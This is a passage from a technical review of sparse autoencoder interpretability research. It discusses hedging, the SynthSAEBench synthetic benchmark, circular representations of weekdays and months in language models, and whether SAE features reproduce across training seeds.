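They then trained weighted Matryoshka SAEs with five levels on Gemma-2-2B, setting each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE at avoiding splitting and at detecting concepts with a single feature. Real concepts have child concepts that occur at very different frequencies, so the weights can reduce both faults on average but are unlikely to remove them.

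### Hedging in real language models

Nobody can compute the angle between an SAE feature and a true feature in a real model, but hedging can be measured indirectly. If an old feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, adding a feature for that concept should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues tested this by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. They also continued to train a copy without the additions, to find out how much the old features would have changed anyway. They then measured how far the extra change in the old decoder directions lay along the 64 new directions, and subtracted the same measure for 64 random directions. They call the average over the old features the hedging degree. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent feature's encoder but not its decoder.

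The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.2-1B as a second model and SAEs of 128 to 65,536 features. The hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, and it did not reach zero even at 65,536. Width affected the hedging degree far more than L0 or layer did. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty. This fits the two-feature experiment, where the penalty prevented hedging between positively correlated features.

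In one example, a newly added feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links but also has other uses. Hedging would be expected in a general feature like this.

The hedging degree is a rough measure, though. Random directions are a weak baseline, because both the new features and the changes in old ones tend to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. Some excess over this baseline would arise even without hedging. The low values for wide SAEs may also understate the problem. Adding 64 features enlarges an SAE of 128 features by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most old features in the larger SAE have no connection with the 64 new concepts, so the average change would be small even if every old feature were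 hedged with some other missing concept.

### A benchmark with 16,384 true features

*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, combines these difficulties on a larger scale. Its standard dataset has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Each true feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other is about 0.15 on average. A few features are present in up to 40% of inputs, but most are rare, some present in as few as 0.05%. Each input contains 34 features on average.

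To decide which features are present in an input, the program draws a number gᵢ from a standard normal distribution for each feature. Feature i is present if gᵢ exceeds a threshold chosen to give the right frequency. For a frequency of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. If the numbers were independent, the features would be too. To correlate them, the program builds each number from 25 random values shared by all features and one private value:

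gᵢ = Fᵢ,₁ε₁ + Fᵢ,₂ε₂ + … + Fᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + rᵢηᵢ

The ε and η values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and rᵢ keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1. Features with similar weights F tend to exceed their thresholds together, and those with opposite weights tend not to. This method, called a Gaussian copula, controls the frequencies and the correlations separately.

The program then arranges about two thirds of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, with up to four children per parent. It removes any child whose parent is absent and keeps at most one child of each parent. It gives each remaining feature a random strength, and a child's strength also grows with its parent's. Finally, it multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results.

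Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features on this data, deliberately fewer than the number of true features. They used three main scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction. F1 measures how well each SAE feature detects the true feature closest to it in direction, averaged over the SAE's features. The third score is the decoder-match MCC, which pairs the L directions wⱼ of the SAE with the N true directions dᵢ so that their average similarity is as high as possible:

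MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × sum over matched pairs of |wⱼ · dᵢ|

An SAE with 4,096 features can therefore score 1 even though 12,288 true features have no match. The score is also not very sensitive to hedging. A direction tilted by 17 degrees from u towards v contains 0.3 times as much v as u, but its similarity to u is still 0.96.

### Good reconstruction, poor features

The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction of the SAE types tested. It has no separate encoder. At each of k steps, it finds the feature direction with the largest projection onto what remains of the activation and subtracts that projection. This avoids a mistake from the earlier hand-made example, in which the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0) contained only passive voice but a Top-K SAE selected past tense and positive sentiment. Matching Pursuit would select passive voice first, because its projection of 2 is the largest,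 and subtracting it would leave nothing.

But its MCC and F1 were poor. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK SAEs were in between and nearly equal. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty did badly on all three scores.

An experiment that varied the number of dimensions helps to explain the result for Matching Pursuit. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more. This lowered explained variance for every type of autoencoder except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. When directions overlap heavily, a flexible search can find combinations that happen to add up to the activation even though the corresponding features are absent. Therefore, using a more powerful encoder than the usual single linear step does not guarantee better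 features if training rewards only reconstruction.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on the same dataset, with different training settings. Its recovery score is the mean of the highest cosine similarities between true and learned directions. Unlike the decoder-match MCC, this score does not require matching the directions one-to-one.

| Type | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
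|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Top-K at k = 20 and BatchTopK at k = 100 explain almost the same share of the variance, but their recovery scores are 0.644 and 0.489. Matryoshka SAEs rank last in the table but first in *SynthSAEBench*. The two papers use different scores and settings. *Sanity Checks* reused the settings from its own synthetic experiments, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted part of the Matryoshka loss, which improved their results. The ranking of SAE types is therefore less certain than the finding that good reconstruction does not guarantee good features.

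No type of SAE was a reliable detector. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their success shows that a linear classifier can find the information in the activations. As with first letters, a higher L0 increased recall but reduced precision, so no choice of L0 made the SAEs match the probes.

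Better SAEs soon closed this gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a blog post from March 2026, reports that Claude, working alone overnight, raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, and with occasional human suggestions, the F1 reached 0.97. For one of the improvements, Claude turned a dictionary-learning algorithm published in 2010 into an encoder and combined it with the Matryoshka loss. The decoder-match MCC was still well below 1, so these SAEs were much better at detecting the true features than at matching their directions. In the comments, the post's author suspected that many of the gains were specific to this one synthetic dataset, and planned to test the method on variants with other correlations and frequencies.

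### How much correlation did the benchmark test?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the correlations by setting the typical size of the weights F to values between 0 and 0.25 (the standard value is 0.1). As correlation increased, explained variance rose for all types except Matryoshka, where inactive features were probably the cause. F1 fell slightly, and MCC had no clear trend. Hedging would produce this combination of higher explained variance and lower F1, since a mixed feature reconstructs more of the activation but detects its own concept less well.

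The correlations in this experiment were very weak, so the small effect does not mean that SAEs cope well with correlated concepts. With 25 shared values and weights of about 0.1, the numbers gᵢ of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05. Comparing the numbers with thresholds weakens the correlation further. For two features that are each present in 5% of inputs, the correlation between their presence is only about 0.01, compared with 0.13 in the positively correlated condition of the two-feature experiment.

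The highest settings also added little correlation. To keep the variance of gᵢ at 1, the program shrinks all the weights if the shared part becomes too large for any feature. With 16,384 features, this should begin at a weight size of about 0.13, so larger settings produce practically the same correlations. At those settings, the typical correlation between two features that are each present in 5% of inputs stays below 0.02.

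Strong dependence between features in the benchmark comes mainly from the hierarchy, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe as a more extreme form of correlation. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the hierarchy's depth. But the scores are averages over thousands of features, most nearly unrelated, and such averages can hide the entanglement of a single pair, as with Träuble and colleagues' image models. Testing how SAEs handle concepts such as tense and sentiment in a biased sample of texts would require correlating chosen pairs of non-hierarchical features at, say, 0.5 and scoring those pairs separately.

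### What carries over to real models

*SynthSAEBench* calls its data a best case for SAEs because every true feature is a direction by construction. Hedging and absorption occur even here, where the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true. They therefore can't be explained by concepts not being represented as directions, as SAE failures on language models might be. Their causes are also present in language models, where some concepts imply others, some merely occur together, and there are probably more concepts than an SAE has features.

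The benchmark is harder than a large model in one respect, because its feature directions overlap more. The average overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour falls as the number of dimensions grows, roughly as √(log N / D) for N features in D dimensions. By the paper's calculation, even ten trillion features would overlap less in 6,000 dimensions than 16,384 do in 768. Failures that depend on overlap, such as that of Matching Pursuit, may therefore be milder in large models. More dimensions would not reduce hedging or absorption, since both occurred in the small experiments even though the directions were perpendicular.

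Success on synthetic data carries over less easily to language models. Researchers have to choose the number of true features, their correlations and the depth of the hierarchy without knowing the right values for any language model. An SAE can do well because its design happens to suit those choices. Real models also contain concepts that are not single directions. Even if a method avoids hedging when the SAE is wide enough, researchers would not know how wide to make it, because nobody knows how many features a particular language model requires.

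## Days of the week and other concepts that need several dimensions

In the synthetic experiments so far, every true feature was a single direction, but language models encode some concepts in more than one dimension. The best-known example is the day of the week, which several models arrange in a circle, so no single direction represents it. Researchers disagree about whether an SAE that spreads such a concept over many features has failed.

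### Rings of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group formed a ring of the seven days in calendar order, and others formed rings of months and of the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had rings of days and months. A ring's radius varied with activation strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

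Any group of features spans several dimensions, so the researchers needed a test of whether a group represents one concept. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds with one direction each might never be active together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are uncorrelated but not independent (a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0), and rotating the circle gives the same circle.

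Real activations seldom fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two graded scores, one for each way a feature can be reducible. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

The definition is purely statistical, and correlation can make its results misleading. A rotation can make any jointly normal variables independent, so height and foot length, from the earlier example, are reducible. But if they are correlated, the only rotation that makes them independent gives the size and proportion latents. The test may therefore correctly show that a group holds two concepts but identify the wrong two.

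### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested the models on 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's output score was on average 2.58 higher than the old answer's. The plane found through the SAE gave a margin of 2.01 at that layer, but it worked better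 than the fitted map at other layers. At layer 6, it gave a margin of 2.32, while the map fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

These interventions show that the model reads the day named in the prompt from the plane, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the sum into a plain addition prompt, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never a month. At least in this model, the circle therefore stores the day or month, and the calculation uses a different format.

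The points between neighbouring days also seem to represent nothing. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. However, clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved activations about as far as clock times did. When the researchers moved the activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the ring consists of seven discrete states. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour,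 might behave differently.

### Two coordinates or seven features

Suppose a featurizer outputs the cosine and sine of each day's angle:

| Day | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The cosine is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The sine takes seven different values, but Monday's lies between Friday's and Thursday's, so no single threshold separates Monday from the other days. Together, the two coordinates identify every day. For example, 0.62 × cosine + 0.78 × sine equals 1 on Tuesday and at most 0.62 on any other day.

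Scores that require one feature per concept nevertheless indicate a failure. If the concepts are seven equally common yes-or-no labels, such as "it is Monday", no direction in the plane has a correlation above 0.58 with any of them. Averaged over all seven days, MCC is 0.16, and D is 0.09 with a least-squares probe. Both scores would be 1 if the experimenter had instead labelled each day by the cosine and sine of its angle.

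An SAE could also use seven features, each pointing towards one day and active only on that day. With the yes-or-no labels, this solution has an MCC and D of 1. Its sparsity penalty is also lower, because one active day feature has a penalty of 1, while the cosine and sine solution has a penalty of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27 over the week even if we allow negative coefficients. The feature list no longer shows that Tuesday comes after Monday, but the angles between the decoder directions still do.

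On a continuous circle, many more features would be necessary. If only one of N evenly spaced features can be active, the worst reconstruction error on a circle of radius 1 is sin(π/N). This is 0.43 for seven features, and bringing it below 0.1 takes 32. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version. If a concept fills part of a d-dimensional space and at most k < d features can be active for it, the number of features must grow at least in proportion to

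(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

as the permitted error ε shrinks. They also prove that the ordinary sparsity penalty favours extra directions even when d features could reconstruct the concept exactly. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 SAE features for their responses to the names of months.

### What each type of SAE can isolate

The shapes an SAE can isolate depend on its activation rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) analyses this through a feature's receptive field, the set of activations for which the feature is active. A ReLU feature is active wherever w·x + b is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. JumpReLU has the same limitation.

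A Top-K feature activates only if its value is among the k largest, so without constant terms its receptive field consists of cones starting at the origin, and it separates concepts by angle. If three concepts lie in the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, a ReLU feature can isolate the farthest one but not the middle one, and a Top-K SAE without constant terms cannot separate any of them. Fixing k also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of features.

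Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to overcome both limitations. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and responds to distance instead of direction:

f(x) = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

Sparsemax replaces a list of numbers with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the features are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active features can vary with the input.

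The researchers tested these predictions on clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that a line could not separate. The best Top-K features had moderate scores for both clusters, and the best SpaDE features scored 1 for both. Another experiment used clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A Top-K SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas the other types adjusted the number of active features. SpaDE also had the best single features for classes of photographs in the vision model DINOv2.

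These concepts were mutually exclusive, however, and SpaDE handles concepts that occur together badly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains why. SpaDE's features add up to 1, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of prototypes. If a text mentions both a day and a colour, the activation contains the sum of the two, so prototypes near the data have to represent combinations such as "Tuesday and red". Seven days and ten colours would need 70 prototypes instead of 17 features, and none of the 70 would stand for Tuesday alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the standard types.

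### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked how ordinary SAEs represent concept manifolds, the lines, curves and surfaces along which a concept's values lie in activation space. They distinguish three possibilities:

- Capture: one small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole manifold. The group has no more features than the manifold has dimensions in activation space, which is two for a circle and three for a helix.
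- Shattering: different features cover different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
- Dilution: several features are active at each point, their ranges overlap, and no small group reconstructs the whole.

Two features are not always enough to represent a circle. ReLU features cannot be negative, so covering the whole circle takes at least three directions unless the decoder's constant term compensates.

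The researchers first trained Top-K SAEs on synthetic activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with k near 4, and larger values produced dilution. Even the best result was a compromise, because the manifolds need 2.6 dimensions on average and four active features are too few to capture four of them completely.

They then collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, including days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. They trained five types of SAE (ReLU with the ordinary penalty, JumpReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with about 33,000 or 66,000 features. For each concept, they repeatedly added the feature whose direction explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the selected features reconstructed the manifold.

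None of the SAE types achieved capture. The explained variance kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Individual features still responded in an orderly way. Among the features that responded to calendar years, some followed the last digit, activating once every ten years, and others followed the decade. But the main curve averages over all nine concepts and five SAE types, so it cannot show that every concept is diluted. The days of the week look closer to shattering, because different features dominated for different days.

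If a concept is spread over many features, someone has to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each feature was active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which comes from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Within a group, J should be positive under capture, negative under shattering, and a mix of both under dilution. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, J clearly separated the concepts, but the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. The method also found an unexpected group of features that tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

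J removes indirect associations, but two different concepts that directly predict each other will still have a strong coupling. In a biased sample of texts, the method could wrongly group past tense and positive sentiment as parts of one concept.

### Is a split concept a failure?

Those who regard splitting as a failure want features and concepts to match one to one, the ideal that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes. They think splits make features unreliable and a better SAE would have fewer splits. *DECODE* (2026) singles out "incoherent splitting", where the boundary between two features is arbitrary. Absorption, as in the S feature that missed "short", fits this description well.

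Others, including Bhalla and colleagues, think the right unit is a group of features. They expect any SAE built from single directions to split a curved concept among several features, with neighbouring features covering neighbouring values. They also predict that steering one feature will push activations off the manifold, and that steering along the manifold will change behaviour in an orderly way.

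Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about steering in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly through adjacent days, whereas moving in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent ones. This supports the group view, but layer 28 is close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 on the same prompts, the answer changed in steps. So the order of the days is real, but the smoothness may come from intervening at such a late layer.

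The fact that an SAE splits a concept into several features is, alone, weak evidence about how the model stores that concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the training objective makes SAEs split hierarchical concepts whether or not the model encodes the hierarchy. Whether a split does harm depends on the task. A Tuesday feature is enough to detect Tuesdays, but someone who wants to remove all information about the day has to edit the whole group of day features.

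If groups are the right unit, a featurizer could learn them directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, which activate whole blocks of directions at a time. In vision models, these featurizers described activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested them on synthetic data with 64 straight and 64 curved concepts, and varied whether the concepts occurred together. The table gives the average R² for recovering each concept's contribution to the activation.

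| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Both methods that grouped features after training relied on activation statistics and did worse when concepts were correlated. Blocks learned during training were unaffected. The comparison favours blocks somewhat, because each block had three directions, enough for the largest concept in the data.

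Even in this favourable setting, some concepts were still split between two blocks, and which concepts were split varied between training runs. A modified selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data. Some blocks combined up to three one-dimensional concepts. In two real vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most concepts were still spread over several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

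## Whether two training runs find the same features

In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic test, the concepts that were split between two blocks varied from one training run to the next. This raises doubts about SAE features in general, because if the network itself determined the features, an SAE retrained on the same activations should find them again. Researchers can test this by changing only the seed, the number that determines the random weights training starts from.

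### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

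Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of one run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature it was paired with in another run responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

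A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but two features can reach it when one mixes in a lot of another direction. For example, a feature with direction u has a similarity of 0.71 with a feature that blends u equally with a perpendicular direction v, so the two would count as shared. Even the 42% may therefore include pairs that represent somewhat different concepts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and this still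 did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

Both studies found ReLU SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty more stable than Top-K SAEs. In GPT-2, only 0.3% of the ReLU SAEs' features were unstable at an L0 of 62, but these SAEs explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for Top-K SAEs at an L0 of 64). Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, although descriptions written by language models still predicted when many of the features would be active. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that is not apparent from interpretability scores.

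### Does more data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with SAEs trained on 500 million activations. The table gives the share of features that were shared under Paulo and Belrose's definition.

| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
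| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data clearly helped, even though reconstruction with 5 million activations was already close to that of the large-data SAEs. But the comparison probably doesn't measure dependence on the seed, because both runs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints as examples, the feature has the same position in both SAEs (for instance, number 2782 matches number 2782), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Runs with different seeds might agree less.

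More training data is unlikely to make two runs find all the same features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of two runs converge as data grows if the training objective has only one best set of features and training finds it, but neither condition depends on the amount of data.

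### Shared subspaces

Some features may be unstable because the data doesn't determine a single set of directions. If a model stores a concept in a plane, as with the days of the week, an SAE can cover the plane with several sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. Two runs would then cover the same plane with different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic case with 32 dimensions, in which 80 true features had unrestricted directions and 20 more lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. If the usual threshold of 0.7 applied, rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this low rate, because four evenly spaced directions would come within 45 degrees of any other direction in the plane, which is close enough to match. The SAEs may have covered the plane poorly or mixed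 it with other directions.

In GPT-2, the main directions of the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for its own. However, the effective dimension of this subspace was about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features. Agreement on such a large subspace is weak evidence about any single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one cause of instability and do not claim that they account for every unstable feature.

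### Conditions for a unique answer

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, asked when the true features are the only solution. In their model, n independent true features share fewer than n dimensions, and each is absent with probability S. The SAE uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues give three conditions for recovering the true features. An example that helps to explain these conditions has three true features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

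- The true features must be extremely sparse (S close to 1), so that nearly every non-empty input contains just one. If the features with directions (0, 1) and (0, −1) are both present at strength 1, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for an empty input. (The paper's first version uses a different input, with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) present, but ReLU recovers that one correctly.)
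- The SAE needs a sparse activation function such as ReLU or Top-K. Without one, its three outputs are linear functions of two numbers. It could then reconstruct (0, −1) perfectly by giving the feature for (0, 1) a value of −1. Adding a sparsity penalty to a linear encoder does not solve this.
- The SAE needs at least n features. With only two, an SAE that recovered (1, 0) and (0, 1) would output zero for (0, −1). Training can reduce this error by making one feature serve two concepts, much as in hedging.

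Extreme sparsity requires each input to contain at most one concept, which is stricter than requiring each concept to be rare. If inputs contain 0.1 concepts on average, about 95% of non-empty inputs contain exactly one, but with an average of 1, only 58% do. If each input contains about 100 of a million possible concepts, each concept is absent 99.99% of the time, yet almost no input contains exactly one. The condition also leaves out correlation between concepts, since they cannot occur together.

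Cui and colleagues call the conditions both necessary and sufficient, but their counterexamples show only that recovery can fail without them. It can also succeed, as when Chanin and colleagues' four-feature SAE recovered independent true features without such extreme sparsity.

For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues give each coordinate i of the activation its own weight γᵢ in the reconstruction error:

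loss = γ₁²(x₁ − x̂₁)² + γ₂²(x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

An ordinary SAE minimises the error in the activation, which differs from the error in the true features when their directions overlap. Putting less weight on the coordinates where they overlap reduces the difference. In the example, (0, 1) and (0, −1) both use the second coordinate, so each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other, while the ideal values are 1 and 0. Setting γ₂² to 0.5 changes the dot products to 0.5 and −0.5, which halves the total squared deviation from the ideal. Weighting cannot remove the deviation entirely when there are more true features than dimensions, and it cannot restore features that have cancelled.

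The true directions of a language model are unknown, so Cui and colleagues base the weights on variance. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The gain is only weak evidence that the method recovers the true directions better, because such scores can be high even for a network with random parameters.

### Other solutions and feature anchoring

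Cui and colleagues proved uniqueness only for an SAE with exactly as many features as there are true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a wider SAE can have a reconstruction error near zero without recovering any true feature. For example, let two concepts have the directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and give a ReLU SAE three features with the directions

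a = (1, 1)/√2, b = (1, −1)/√2, c = (−1, 1)/√2

The SAE rebuilds u as (a + b)/√2, v as (a + c)/√2 and u + v as √2a. It reconstructs every combination of the two concepts perfectly, whatever their strengths, but has no separate feature for either. Tang and colleagues' analysis omits the sparsity penalty, which would count against this solution on inputs with one concept. The penalty on those inputs is 1.41, compared with 1 if each concept had its own feature.

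Training can also stop before it reaches the best solution, and Tang and colleagues prove that many such stopping points exist. In one of their examples, an SAE has two features. One is dead, meaning it is never active, and the other responds equally to u and v and has the decoder direction (u + v)/2. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder slightly does not reduce the error. The total error for u alone and v alone is 1. A clean feature for u would also leave an error of 1, because v would be missing, so separating the concepts would not reduce the error while the other feature remains dead. Resetting dead features can help, and it lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

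Their main remedy is feature anchoring. It adds a penalty that keeps the encoder and decoder directions of some features close to directions known in advance:

loss = reconstruction error + λ(‖W₁…ₖ − A‖² + ‖D₁…ₖ − A‖²)

A contains the k known directions, and the other two matrices contain the directions of the first k SAE features. Fixing some features is meant to leave fewer wrong solutions for the rest.

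They tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features present at a time. With anchoring, a Top-K SAE recovered 87.6% of the remaining true features at a similarity above 0.95, up from 84.9%. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 89.4%, up from 84.8%. The gains are modest, and the high baselines also show that SAEs can recover most independent features without extreme sparsity.

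The effect was much larger on CLIP, a model that encodes images. The anchors were the average activations for 30 classes of photograph, and the average similarity between these class averages and their closest Top-K SAE features rose from 0.52 to 0.85. But part of this increase may come from what all the class averages have in common, since Tang and colleagues did not subtract the average over all images. Class averages also have the same weakness as difference-in-means probes. If most photographs of horses contain grass, the anchor for horses will partly represent grass, and every training run that uses it will have the same error.

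*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) changes the training algorithm instead. It proves that adapting the encoder's constant terms during training recovers all true features if the data follow the paper's own statistical model.

### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues require two runs to agree on the feature directions and on which features are active for each input. Agreement on directions alone isn't enough, because two SAEs with identical directions could describe the same input differently and both reconstruct it perfectly. In the earlier hand-made SAE, for example, the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0) could be passive voice at strength 2, or past tense at 1.2 plus positive sentiment at 1.6.

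Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) makes up to three changes to a Top-K SAE:

- It keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, so features can be negative. An ordinary Top-K SAE often learns two opposite directions where a single signed feature would do.
- It penalises overlap between features that are likely to be active together. For each input, it takes the 2k features with the largest values before selection and adds up the squared cosine similarities between their directions. For two features with similarity c, the penalty is c². This pushes the SAE towards directions for which an activation has only one sparse description.
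- It encodes in five steps instead of one. The features selected in one step help to determine the values in the next, so a strong feature can suppress others that merely overlap with it.

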